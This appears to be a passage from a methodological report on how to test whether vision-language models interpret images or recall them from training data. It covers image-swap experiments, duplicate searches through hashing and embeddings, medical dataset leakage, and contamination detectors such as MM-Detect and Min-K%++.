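Both swaps are necessary because a model might change its answer whenever the picture changes, whatever the new picture shows. The measure of image use is therefore a difference:

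$$\text{image use} = \text{answers changed by opposite swap} - \text{answers changed by same-answer swap}$$

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite answer and 25.7% when the new X-ray had the same answer, so it scored 22.7, the difference between the two. A model that interpreted every X-ray correctly would score 100, and one that ignored the images would score 0. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 0 because it answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% of its answers after one kind of swap and 13.6% after the other, so its changes barely depended on what the X-rays showed.

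The three multimodal models that did use the images were Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemma-4-26B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. When the X-ray was replaced with one that made the opposite answer correct, they still repeated their original answer on about half of the questions they had first answered correctly.

Lotfinia and colleagues also removed the X-rays, and Gemma-4-26B then declined every question about whether a finding was present. On its own, this result would misleadingly suggest that the model depended completely on the image. It had kept 46% of its correct answers when shown an opposite X-ray. How a model responds without an image may differ from how it reaches an answer with one.

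In a simpler swap, Li and colleagues replaced the images in 100 of LabOPBench's chemistry questions with ones that didn't match the experiment, while keeping the format and the type of task. The eight models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. GPT-5.5's score fell the most, from 43.5% to 19.5%, and the smallest drop was 12.9 points.

This is good evidence that the models' answers depended on the images. But the models might score higher than 19.3% from the text alone, because a mismatched image can mislead a model into an answer it wouldn't have given without an image. Recall of the original images is an unlikely explanation for the higher score, since many LabOPBench images are probably unpublished.

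Swapping one published image for another can't show whether a model is interpreting the images or recalling them. If a tester replaces one well-known micrograph with another, a model that remembers both captions will change its answer correctly without interpreting either picture, so the replacement images need to be unpublished too.

### Explaining a high score without images

A model can score highly without the images for three reasons. It may have trained on the test's questions and answers, which is contamination. The questions may also be easy to guess, or the model may have enough background knowledge to work out the answers from the text, as a specialist might.

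**Leaked text** is least likely when the questions are private. SEE allows a rough check because 67 of its questions are withheld. Han and colleagues report scores for 12 models with the images removed, on both the full set and the public questions, so the score on the withheld questions can be calculated by subtraction. The models averaged about 21% on the withheld questions and 20% on the public ones. If they had memorised many of the public questions or the findings behind them, they should have scored higher on the public ones. With so few withheld questions, though, this check could miss a small difference.

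A private test can also contain questions that a model can guess without the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, without any of the X-rays. It outscored the leading multimodal models on a private portion of the test and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model they started with was a year older than ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have trained on the private questions. It more probably did well because the private questions followed the same patterns as the public ones.

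A simple way to look for guessable questions is to give a model only the options. Models scored up to 44% on MicroVQA this way, which suggests that the correct options still stand out, since background knowledge is of limited use without a question. An unbalanced set of answers also makes questions guessable. In one part of the chest X-ray study, every patient had the finding asked about. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% there because it answered "yes" to nearly every question.

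**Background knowledge** is harder to separate from guessing, and whether it is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. Doctors should use a patient's history, so a medical exam can reasonably reward a model for doing so, but a test of how well a model interprets micrographs should not reward answers based on background knowledge. One check would be to give specialists the text without the images. If they also do well, the text contains enough information for someone with the right training to answer the questions.

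A tester can prevent all three by asking the same question about images with different correct answers. In another part of their study, Lotfinia and colleagues chose 50 X-rays with and 50 without each of 13 findings, and asked the same question about all 100 X-rays for a given finding. A model that uses only the text can't tell the two groups apart, so it can do no better than chance. Including micrographs from before the drug took effect, as suggested earlier, works the same way as long as the question doesn't reveal when each picture was taken.

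When the questions already exist, a tester comparing published and unpublished images should run the image-removed test on both groups. In the earlier example, a model scored 70% on published micrographs and 58% on unpublished ones. Suppose it scores 50% and 45% without the images. The text then accounts for about 5 points of the 12-point gap, either because the questions about published images leaked or because their wording makes them easier to answer. The other 7 points appear only when the model has the images, so they could come from memorised figures or from published images being clearer. The split is approximate, because an image helps less on questions the model can already answer from the text.

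## How can anyone check that an image is new to the model?

All the comparisons above depend on the unpublished images being new to the model. An image's owner may be right that the file is unpublished but not know that a cropped copy, a similar picture or a written account of the same result is public. A claim that an image is new can therefore mean several things.

### Four degrees of newness

From the weakest claim to the strongest, the training data might contain:

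1. no exact copy of the image
2. no near-duplicate either, such as a cropped or recoloured copy
3. no same-source image either, such as another picture of the same specimen
4. no description of the result either.

Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so in practice they ask whether any of these things is public.

Suppose the micrograph from the drug experiment is a single file on a laboratory's hard drive that nobody has uploaded. It passes the first test. But two years ago the scientist made a near-duplicate by cropping it and brightening the green for a conference poster, which the organisers posted online. Same-source images are public too. Her thesis, free on the university's website, shows the neighbouring field of view on the same slide, and a collaborator has deposited the rest of that day's images in a public repository. A preprint also reports that the drug drives the protein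 into the nucleus. The scientist can truthfully say that she has never published the file, but a model may have trained on all the other material.

How new an image must be depends on what the tester wants to claim. The first two degrees rule out recall of the picture itself. A model could still recognise the experiment from the neighbouring field and repeat the thesis caption, so ruling that out requires the third degree. Ruling out knowledge of the finding requires the fourth, which testers often can't achieve because laboratories mostly photograph things that somebody has already described. In that case it is easier to include images with a different answer, as suggested earlier.

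The third degree also needs a limit, because if "same source" covers everything from the same microscope, almost no laboratory that publishes its work could supply a new image. A tester should therefore state whether the test image shares a specimen, patient or experiment with the public images, or only an instrument.

### What the owner can document

The owner is often the only person who knows that an image appeared in a poster or thesis, so it makes sense to ask her first. But she may have forgotten a talk she gave years ago, and she may not know what collaborators and former students did with their copies. A tester will learn more by asking everyone who had the file whether it appeared in any posters, talks, theses, preprints or data deposits than by asking the owner whether it is unpublished.

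A microscope typically records the time of capture in the original image file. If that time is later than the model's training cut-off, the model cannot have trained on the image or any copy of it. No other kind of evidence can prove this without access to the training data. The model may still have trained on older pictures of the same specimen or earlier reports of the result.

The date has to be right, though. Instrument clocks can be wrong, people can edit timestamps, and exporting an old image may stamp the new file with the date of export. The original instrument file is therefore better evidence than an exported image, especially if its date matches the laboratory notebook and the microscope's booking log.

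The tester must also know which version of the model they used, because a later version may have a later cut-off. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 studies of language models in radiology. Only 27.6% of the studies gave the exact version of the model, and 35.8% gave the date the researchers used it. Without the version, a reader can't compare an image's date with the model's cut-off.

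### How to search for copies

When the dates don't settle the question, a tester can look for copies of the image. The simplest way is a reverse image search, in which a search engine looks for pages containing a given picture. Datta and colleagues did this for the scans in RadLE. However, a search engine covers only pages it has indexed, and it may miss a figure inside a PDF, one panel of a larger figure, or a picture in a compressed data archive. The tester also has to send the image to the search company.

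A search also can't find pictures that have disappeared from the web since someone collected them for training. One of the collections that Ramos, Ramos and Garcia studied in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) consists of links to about 3.3 million captioned images. They could download only about 2.9 million because the other links no longer worked. A model trained when the links were new could have learned from the missing pictures.

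A tester who has a copy of a training set can use software to compare the test image with every picture in it. The strictest comparison uses a file fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. Identical files have identical fingerprints, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint.

Developers routinely make such changes. For *FineVision* (2025), Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues combined more than 200 public datasets into an open training set with 17 million images. They converted every image to the same colour format and shrank any with a side longer than 2,048 pixels. A large micrograph in that collection would no longer match the fingerprint of the laboratory's original.

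#### Perceptual hashing

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how a picture looks. A common version works as follows:

1. Shrink the picture to a small grey square.
2. Measure its broad patterns of light and dark.
3. Record a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each that is weaker.
4. Count how many digits differ between two pictures. A small number suggests that one is a copy of the other.

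*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) used 256-digit hashes to check whether three sets of icons overlapped. It found no near-duplicates between the purely pictorial icons and the other two sets, but 3.8% of the icons in one of those two sets had a near-duplicate in the other.

Hashing is fast and can usually still match an image after it has been resized or recompressed. But cropping or rotating an image moves its patterns, so a hash can easily miss a micrograph that was cropped or rotated for a poster. Hashing may also produce false matches between fluorescence images, because many of them show a few bright shapes on a black background.

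#### Searching with image embeddings

The image encoders used in multimodal models can also find copies, because they give similar pictures similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The usual measure of similarity between a test image's list $q$ and a training image's list $c$ is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The software finds each test image's nearest neighbour, the training image most similar to it, and flags the pair if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

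Ramos and colleagues used this method to separate "hard" leakage, where images are identical (threshold 0.98), from "soft" leakage, where they are nearly identical (threshold 0.95). To test the thresholds, they cropped, rotated, blurred or recoloured 5,000 photographs and searched for the originals in a collection of about 32,000.

Both thresholds caught every unaltered photograph, but the stricter one caught only 8% of the altered copies and the looser one 16%. Some of the alterations were severe, such as inverting all the colours, so the method may do better on ordinary crops. The researchers chose high thresholds to avoid false matches, and they acknowledge that they may have missed other leaked images.

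The results also depend on the encoder. CLIP was better than another encoder, DINOv2, at matching photographs that had been cropped or rotated, but DINOv2 was better when the colours had been changed. A laboratory that often recolours its micrographs might need both.

#### How much a clean search proves

A search that finds no copy makes it less likely that the model trained on one, but often by very little. Let $p$ be the chance, before searching, that the training data contain a copy, and let $d$ be the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing and false matches are negligible, the remaining chance is

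$$P(\text{copy} \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%, any copy has been altered, and the tester can search half the places where it might be. If the software recognises 16% of altered copies, $d$ is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, and a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a copy only from 10% to 9.3%. Even perfect software would lower it only to 5.3%, because half the places remain unsearched. For a commercial model, nobody outside the company knows what share of the training data a search has covered, so outside testers can only guess $d$.

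### What searches of known data have found

Datasets with different names can share many images, so a different name doesn't show that a test set is new to the model. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) describes a model that matches pictures to Vietnamese text. Its developers planned to test it on a captioning dataset called KTVIC, but first searched their training images and found near-duplicates of 401 of KTVIC's 558 test images, which left only 157 to use. A second test set, of 3,600 images, had no near-duplicates in the training images.

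The ViCLIP-OT paper counted a similarity of 0.8 or more as a match. Wiedmann and colleagues used the same type of copy-detection encoder but required 0.95 when they compared FineVision with the images in 66 public tests, so the two projects' overlap figures are not comparable. Wiedmann and colleagues did not consider a match definite evidence of contamination, and they left the flagged images in the training set they released. Their search software is public, so a laboratory could check a private micrograph against FineVision without sending the image to anyone.

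Ramos and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of about 407 million captioned web images that many developers have used for training. They found exact or near copies of between 1.8% and 10.7% of the images in five well-known tests. They also report that CLIP's developers had earlier found overlaps of up to 21.5% between their training data and various tests. The tests without substantial overlap were either synthetic or made after CLIP's training cut-off, which supports using dates as evidence.

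Near copies also seem to matter for accuracy. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 67.7% of the ImageNet test photographs that had a near copy in the training data, compared with 54.8% of a random sample of the same size. Ramos and colleagues attribute the gap to memorisation, but photographs with near copies online may show common, easily recognised things, and a random sample doesn't control for that. Many of the "soft" matches also showed the same person or object in a different pose, so they were closer to same-source images than to altered copies.

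#### Chest X-rays that look alike

A flagged match can also show an entirely different subject. This happened in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, where Xu and colleagues searched PubMed Central figures for images from the medical test SLAKE. Their two encoders flagged only 19 and 4 images (the 19.8% and 4.2% mentioned earlier), or 20 different images in total.

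To set each threshold, they measured how close each of 5,000 PubMed Central figures was to its nearest neighbour in the rest of the collection. They then chose a distance that only 1% of the figures fell below. As a check, they ran 2,000 paintings and 2,000 everyday photographs through the same search, and it flagged none of them.

This check shows that the software doesn't flag just any picture, but not that it can distinguish one chest X-ray from another. When the researchers compared the 20 flagged images with their matches by eye, at most one pair seemed to be the same picture, and the rest showed different patients. Some PubMed Central figures were the nearest neighbour of more than one SLAKE image, as one would expect if the search was finding typical X-rays rather than copies.

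Xu and colleagues interpret the result as "source overlap", meaning that SLAKE's images come from sources much like those behind the PubMed Central figures. They did not trace any pair to the same hospital, so the images might match only because chest X-rays look alike. They also tested the models' answers and found no clear advantage on the flagged images.

Their comparison of SLAKE with a second medical test, VQA-RAD, uses figures from different encoders: 19.8% for SLAKE and about 0.9% for VQA-RAD. The encoder that flagged 19.8% of SLAKE flagged 4.9% of VQA-RAD. With either encoder, SLAKE's rate was four to five times as high as VQA-RAD's, whereas the mismatched figures suggest it was more than twenty times as high.

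Micrographs could easily cause the same difficulty. A search might match the test micrograph with hundreds of pictures of blue nuclei and green protein. Software alone can't tell which, if any, come from the same slide, so someone who knows the images has to look at the matches.

### Images from the same patient or hospital

Near-duplicate images can end up in both training and test data, as happened with BUSI, a breast ultrasound dataset. For *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), Nataraj, Das and colleagues shrank each image to a grey thumbnail of 64 by 64 pixels and looked for pairs with a correlation above 0.98. Of the 78 test images, 20 nearly duplicated an image in the training or tuning data. The researchers think these pairs probably come from the same patients. A search for exact copies would have missed them because the files differ.

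The same method found only one near-duplicate among 681 colonoscopy test images. It also showed that 55 of the 60 images in one colonoscopy test appeared in another test under a different name. A laboratory's images can also circulate under several names, for example when a collaborator includes them in a larger collection.

Patient identifiers are more reliable than appearance for finding images of the same person, as long as they are complete. In a chest X-ray dataset, Nataraj and colleagues found no test patient among the training patients. But 2,354 of the 5,716 training images had no patient identifier, so some of those could still show a test patient.

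Tissue slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, have unusually good records. Each slide's label identifies the hospital that supplied the tissue, the patient and the individual slide. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* used these labels to compare eight training sets with four tests drawn from the archive. One test, WSI-VQA, correctly shared no patients with its own training portion, but every test patient came from a hospital that also appeared in that portion. Another team's training set contained images from every one of the test patients.

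Sharing a hospital matters because each laboratory stains and scans tissue in its own way. The researchers used two encoders to compare pairs of slides and got these average similarities:

| Pair of slides | CONCH encoder | TITAN encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Different hospitals | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Same hospital, different patients | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Same patient | 0.94 | 0.90 |

TITAN's embeddings of patients from the same hospital were far more similar than its embeddings of patients from different hospitals, and a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the embeddings with high accuracy. If one hospital supplied mostly cases of a particular cancer, a model could learn to associate that hospital's staining with the diagnosis and do well on new patients from the same hospital without learning much about the disease.

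The effect of this overlap on scores is less certain. The researchers ran one model on a test in which some patients had appeared in its training data and others had not. Accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points higher for the patients in the training data, in each of four groups of questions. At least two of these groups overlap, although the researchers call them independent. One contains all the uterine cancers, and another combines these with colon cancers. The samples are also small. In the largest comparison, the model got 65.9% of 325 questions right for patients in the training data and 62.1% of 58 for the others. The margin of error on that difference is more than 13 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

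A search by label can miss slides that someone has renamed or re-exported, so the researchers recommend adding perceptual hashing to catch them. For a laboratory's micrographs, slide and experiment numbers would serve the same purpose as the archive's labels, if the laboratory also recorded them for its published images.

### An unsupported claim about skin-cancer images

Researchers often state that their images are new to a model without giving evidence of this kind. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis* (2026), Boostani, Zouboulis and colleagues tested three models on 772 pictures of skin lesions: 402 of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and 370 of conditions that can look like it, such as melanoma and ordinary moles. They write that none of the models had trained on this dataset, "eliminating the risk of prior data familiarity". But in the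 discussion they list as a limitation that they found no details of the models' training data.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. The researchers could know that they had not given the pictures to the companies, but they could not know what the companies had collected elsewhere.

Their claim may still be true. The cancer patients were diagnosed at hospitals in Budapest and Brussels between April 2022 and December 2024, the dataset isn't public, and hospitals don't normally put patients' photographs online. But this evidence covers only the 402 cancer pictures. Boostani and colleagues say the other 370 came from an independent group of patients, but not where or when the pictures were taken. The lead researcher had already published tests of AI models on melanoma, moles and other skin conditions, and the team doesn't say whether any of those pictures were reused.

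Boostani and colleagues give 2024 as the release year of all three models, but ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025. Most of the cancer pictures could therefore have existed before the models' training cut-offs, so the dates don't show that the pictures were new to the models.

The missing evidence does little harm to the study's main conclusion that these models aren't good enough to diagnose this cancer. The best result was 75% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Memorisation would normally raise a score, so the models would probably have done no better without it. The missing evidence would have mattered much more if the researchers had concluded that a model was ready for use in clinics.

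Many medical studies have a more basic problem, because they use images or cases that are already public. Of the 109 studies in Suh and colleagues' review that tested models on radiology cases, 65.1% used public data and 26.6% used data from hospitals. None of the studies that used public cases reworded them. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (2025), a checklist for journals and researchers by Park, Suh and colleagues, now lists the independence of test data as an item to report.

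### What evidence an author could offer instead

An author can't prove what is missing from a secret training set, but can give readers enough information to judge how likely a copy is. For the micrograph, a useful record would include:

- **Dates:** when the microscope captured the image, whether the original file survives, and the exact version and stated cut-off of the model.
- **Copies:** who has had the file, and whether anyone has shown it in public or used it in an earlier test of an AI model.
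- **Related images:** which pictures of the same slide, experiment or patient are public, and where they are.
- **The finding:** whether a paper, preprint, thesis or abstract already reports what the image shows.
- **Searches:** which collections the author searched, with what software and threshold, and what a person saw when they checked the matches.

The author should also measure how well the search works. Ramos and colleagues' method is easy to adapt. The author makes cropped, recoloured and compressed copies of some test images, hides them in a large collection of similar pictures, and counts how many the software finds. If it finds 90 out of 100, a search that turns up no matches is much stronger evidence that an image is new than if it finds 16.

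Much of this record can be public even when the images are not. An author can also publish the file's fingerprint, so that an auditor who later sees the image in private can confirm that nobody has swapped it. Publishing the fingerprint proves that the file existed by that day, but not that the image was made after a model's cut-off.

With such a record, Boostani and colleagues could have made a narrower claim that readers could check. They could have written that they took the cancer photographs at two named hospitals between certain dates, knew of no public copies, and could not rule out copies in the models' training data. They could also have reported a separate score for any photographs taken after all three cut-offs.

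*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* recommends reporting accuracy separately for test cases that overlap with the training data and those that don't. Someone testing a model on micrographs could do the same for each degree of newness, with one score for images that have no known copy, another for images whose slide has never appeared in public, and a third for images whose result nobody has described. If the model does equally well on all three, and the groups are large enough and similarly difficult, related pictures and published findings probably gave it little help.

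## Can a model's own answers reveal which images it was trained on?

Dates, owners' records and searches are evidence of where an image has been. Researchers have also looked for evidence in the model's behaviour, because a model may respond differently to an image it was trained on. A reliable behavioural test would let a tester check a published figure without access to the training data. Existing methods often give false alarms or miss known training examples, and unpublished images help testers measure how often.

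### Shuffling the options and rewording the caption

Song and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA on ScienceQA questions to validate a detection method called MM-Detect. The method makes a change that shouldn't matter to a model that understands the question, then measures how far accuracy falls.

For multiple-choice questions, software shuffles the options so that the correct one moves to a new position. A model that has memorised "the answer is B" will then get the question wrong. For captions, the method has three steps:

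1. Translate the caption into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning.
2. Hide one noun, verb or adjective in the original caption and one in the reworded caption.
3. Show the model the image with each caption and ask for the missing word.

A model that can fill in the hidden word in the original caption but not in the retranslated one may have memorised the original. However, the retranslated caption may be less natural English, and its hidden word may be different, so some models will do worse on it without having memorised anything.

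The method detected contamination that Song and colleagues had introduced deliberately. Shuffling the options hardly changed the accuracy of a LLaVA model that had not trained on ScienceQA, but it lowered the accuracy of models trained on the test questions by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points. On NoCaps, a set of captioned photographs, rewording the captions lowered the clean model's score by 0.9 points and the contaminated models' scores by 3.4 to 6.1. The drop was larger when the training data included more test items.

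The MM-Detect paper tested twelve models on five public datasets and concluded that contamination was widespread. The largest fall in score on multiple-choice questions was 5.3 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ScienceQA's training portion. When the COCO captions were reworded, GPT-4o's score fell by 3.7 points and Claude's by 2.7. On reworded NoCaps captions, the score of the open model Idefics2 fell by 5.1 points, while all three commercial models scored slightly higher.

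Many of the smaller falls in accuracy after shuffling the answer options could be chance. Song and colleagues count a fall of just 0.2 points on multiple-choice questions as minor leakage, which is about three of the 1,340 ScienceQA test questions. After the shuffle, VILA1.5-3B went from right to wrong on 14.8% of these questions and from wrong to right on about 14.3%. With that many changes, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. Claude's 5.3-point fall is too large to be chance, but it could happen without leakage if Claude tends to choose certain positions and the original questions put the right answer there more often.

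Song and colleagues also report that older datasets leak more. Their multiple-choice results fit this, since few models lost accuracy on the newer test, MMStar. But they chose Vintage as the newer caption dataset, and some of the largest drops occurred there, including 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The method can also miss contamination. InternVL2's developers had included ScienceQA in its tuning data, yet shuffling the answer options lowered its accuracy on the training portion by only 0.3 points (from 94.1% to 93.9%, both rounded). A model that has learned to answer the questions will still get them right when the options are reordered. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that developers can defeat the test by shuffling the options during training.

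#### Contamination from text-only training

Song and colleagues also asked whether contamination could begin before a model had trained on any images. They tested six language models that developers had used to build multimodal models, giving them MMStar questions without the images and instructing them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. MMStar's makers had selected questions that need the image. Accuracy ranged from 3.4% for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B. Song and colleagues take the correct answers as a sign that text from the test had leaked into the language models' training data.

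This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Most MMStar questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The instruction was meant to discourage guessing, yet LLaMA2-7B answered "I don't know" to only 238 of 1,000 questions. Without the instruction, its accuracy was 44.8%. If the instruction had changed only those 238 replies, the model would have answered 192 of those questions correctly without it, far too many for lucky guesses. Either the instruction affected its answers in some other way, or the model declined questions that it could answer.

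They also report that multimodal models showed more leakage when their language models did. But the correlation across the six language models is only about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance.

### Editing the image so that the answer changes

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, change the picture itself. One of their examples is a photograph of a road with the question "What is the speed limit on this road?" In the edited version the sign shows a different number, so a model that has memorised the original answer will get it wrong. The procedure is as follows:

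1. Choose one of the wrong options at random to be the new right answer.
2. Have GPT-4o write a detailed description of the scene, changed so that the new answer is correct.
3. Give the description and an outline of the original picture to an image generator, which produces a new picture with the same layout.
4. Discard any picture for which the question no longer has one clear answer.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on the original and edited pictures. If it falls, conclude that the model is contaminated.

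The method assumes that the questions can't be answered without the image, and that the edited images are no harder than the originals. The fourth step left only 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a test on everyday photographs, and about a third of the 1,500 in MMStar.

Park and colleagues tested the method by training two open models on the test questions for one to three passes. The table shows accuracy on MMStar for one of their training methods.

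| Model | Passes over the test | Original images | Edited images | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 1 | 41.8% | 33.3% | −8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 3 | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1 | 89.9% | 60.4% | −29.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

The contaminated models did worse on the edited images than uncontaminated versions of the same models, so memorising the originals had made them worse at answering similar questions. The method also identified models trained on reworded test questions.

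Other methods missed some of these models. One removes the image and looks for a higher text-only score, which would suggest that the model had memorised the questions. But the text-only accuracy of the LLaVA model in the table fell from 19.4% to 8.7% after three passes, even though training had raised its accuracy with the original images. Park and colleagues also judge MM-Detect's option shuffling unreliable, which contrasts with the results Song and colleagues got when they planted contamination themselves.

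Three passes over a test is heavy contamination. In a more realistic experiment, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into about 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA once on the mixture. Its accuracy was 51.8% on the original images and 50.0% on the edited ones. They count this as a successful detection, but the difference is eight questions out of 440, which could be chance. The contamination also didn't raise the score on the original images, which was 52.1% without it.

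The table suggests that the method could also miss mild contamination when the edited images are much easier than the originals, as they were for MMStar. A clean LLaVA model gained 31.5 points on the edited images. If memorisation had added 10 points to its original score, it would still have gained about 21 points, and the method would have classed it as clean. Comparing each model's change with that of a clean control would help, but it would remove the method's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need a control.

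Park and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models, and all four did better on the edited images. Park and colleagues had assumed these models were clean, so the results fit the assumption but don't confirm it.

Pairs of real micrographs would avoid the artefacts that editing can introduce. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA on one half of NaturalBench, which pairs real photographs that have different answers to the same question, and tested it on the other half. The contaminated models' accuracy was 20 to 46 points lower on the second half than on the first, while the clean model's barely changed. In the drug experiment, the published micrograph could be paired with an unpublished one of untreated cells.

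### The déjà vu test

MM-Detect and the edited images show whether memorisation affects answers to a test. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, asked how much of an individual picture a model retains. Their method compares two CLIP models:

1. Divide a collection of image-caption pairs at random into two sets, and train one model on each.
2. Pick a pair from the first set and give both models the caption without the image.
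3. Have each model find the pictures that best match the caption in a separate public collection.
4. Use object-recognition software to list what those pictures contain.
5. Count how many of the listed objects are also in the original training image.

Suppose the caption is "a day at the beach" and the training image also contains a red kayak. A model trained on that image and one trained without it will both find pictures with sand and sea, because beaches usually have them. If only the model trained on the image tends to find kayaks, it has probably memorised something about that picture.

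With 10 million training pairs, the model trained on an image was more often the better of the two at identifying its objects precisely, by 9.1 percentage points. Memorisation declined as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. The models retained far more about a few images than about most, so a low average doesn't rule out strong memorisation of a particular figure.

Training on each pair fewer than the default 200 times reduced the effect. Hiding 30% of the words in the captions during training also reduced it, cutting the margin from 9.1 to 3.4 points, while the model's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%.

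The test is harder to apply to scientific images. Wang and colleagues criticise it for counting objects and ignoring spatial relations and visual patterns. In the example micrograph, the important fact is where the green lies relative to the blue, which a list of objects would leave out.

The method also needs the training set and a second, comparable model. A follow-up by Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, *Measuring Dejavu Memorization Efficiently*, found simpler ways to estimate what a model could guess from general patterns. This let them test existing open models without training another. Those models typically memorised less on average than similar models trained on part of the data. The method still needs access to the model's internal numerical representations, which commercial chatbots don't normally reveal.

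### Three detectors in a medical audit

Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to words. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* applied three such methods to four open models and three medical tests (SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD). It then repeated the analysis with BLIP-2, a general model from 2023. BLIP-2 has no documented training on medical questions, so a method that finds contamination in it is probably responding to something else.

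#### The order of the questions

A public test comes as a file with its questions in a fixed order. If a model has trained on the file, it may assign a higher probability to the questions in that order than in a random one. The tester shuffles the questions 10,000 times and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order}}{10{,}001}$$

A very small $p$ suggests that the model has trained on the file, but this evidence applies to the test as a whole and not to any particular image.

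Two of the twelve combinations of model and test had a $p$ below 0.01. One was LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, at 0.002, but BLIP-2 had a $p$ of 0.0016 on the same test, so Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the file itself, which probably groups questions by source slide. The other was Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, at 0.0005. Xu and colleagues consider this their strongest candidate for memorisation, because BLIP-2 showed nothing unusual there. On another collection, OmniMedVQA, all five medical and general models they tested had low $p$ values, but BLIP-2 did not.

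Even these results are open to doubt. In the original method, the model processes the questions one after another, so if it has memorised their order, each question is easier to predict from the ones before it. Xu and colleagues write that they can run new shuffles from saved scores for individual questions, without running the model again. If so, the model never processed the questions in a different order, and the calculation can only detect a pattern in where the easy and hard questions fall in the file, not whether the model memorised their order.

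Another of their checks supports this doubt. When they sorted OmniMedVQA by answer length, the same five models had low values again, although probably nobody had trained them on a file sorted that way. BLIP-2's result was normal for this order too, so its normal result on the published order may only mean that it is insensitive to such patterns.

#### Unusually predictable answers

Min-K%++ is a score for how predictable a model finds a piece of text, here the reference answer to a question. For each word or piece of a word $x_t$, the tester calculates

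$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability the model gave it, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and spread of the log probabilities across all the words the model could have produced at that point. The score is the average of the lowest values, in this case the lowest 20%. Most texts contain a few surprising words, so a high score on even the least predictable ones suggests that the model has trained on the text.

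Some answers are easy for any model, so Xu and colleagues subtracted the other models' median score on the same question from each model's score. On SLAKE, CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, and LLaVA-OneVision each exceeded the threshold on about 24% of the questions. Adding BLIP-2 to the group weakened what had looked like strong evidence of contamination, because BLIP-2 exceeded the threshold on 19.8% of the questions, almost the same as the other two models' recalculated rates.

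The cause was that Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had low scores throughout SLAKE, which pulled the median down and made the other models' scores look high. All the flagged questions had short, restricted answers, such as "yes" or the name of an organ. Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with no contamination.

#### Agreement between models

If two separately built models do unusually well on the same questions, they may have trained on the same material. Xu and colleagues listed each model's 25 highest-scoring questions on each test and counted how many appeared on both lists. On SLAKE, CheXagent's and LLaVA-OneVision's lists were identical, whereas chance would produce an overlap of less than one question.

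BLIP-2's list was identical too. It shared 21 of 25 questions with CheXagent's list even on VQA-RAD, where the other methods had found no clear sign of contamination. Xu and colleagues therefore retracted their earlier interpretation that the models had shared training data. They advise against using either this method or the Min-K%++ comparison without an outside control.

### Unpublished images as known non-members

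BLIP-2 was useful because it had probably not trained on the tests. Unpublished images allow a similar check that starts from the images instead of the model. They are known non-members, meaning examples known not to have been in the training data, as long as their dates or history support that. If a detector flags one as training data, that is a false alarm.

Without a false-alarm rate, a detector's results are hard to interpret. Suppose it flags 30 of 100 published micrographs. If it also flags 30 of 100 comparable unpublished ones, there is no evidence that the model trained on any of the published images. If it flags only 10 of the unpublished ones, some of the published images probably were in the training data. The smallest share that fits the results is

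$$m_{\min} = \frac{r - f}{1 - f}$$

where $r$ is the share of published images flagged and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Here that is (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 22%. The true share could be higher, because the detector may miss some training images. The calculation also doesn't identify which of the 30 flagged images the model trained on.

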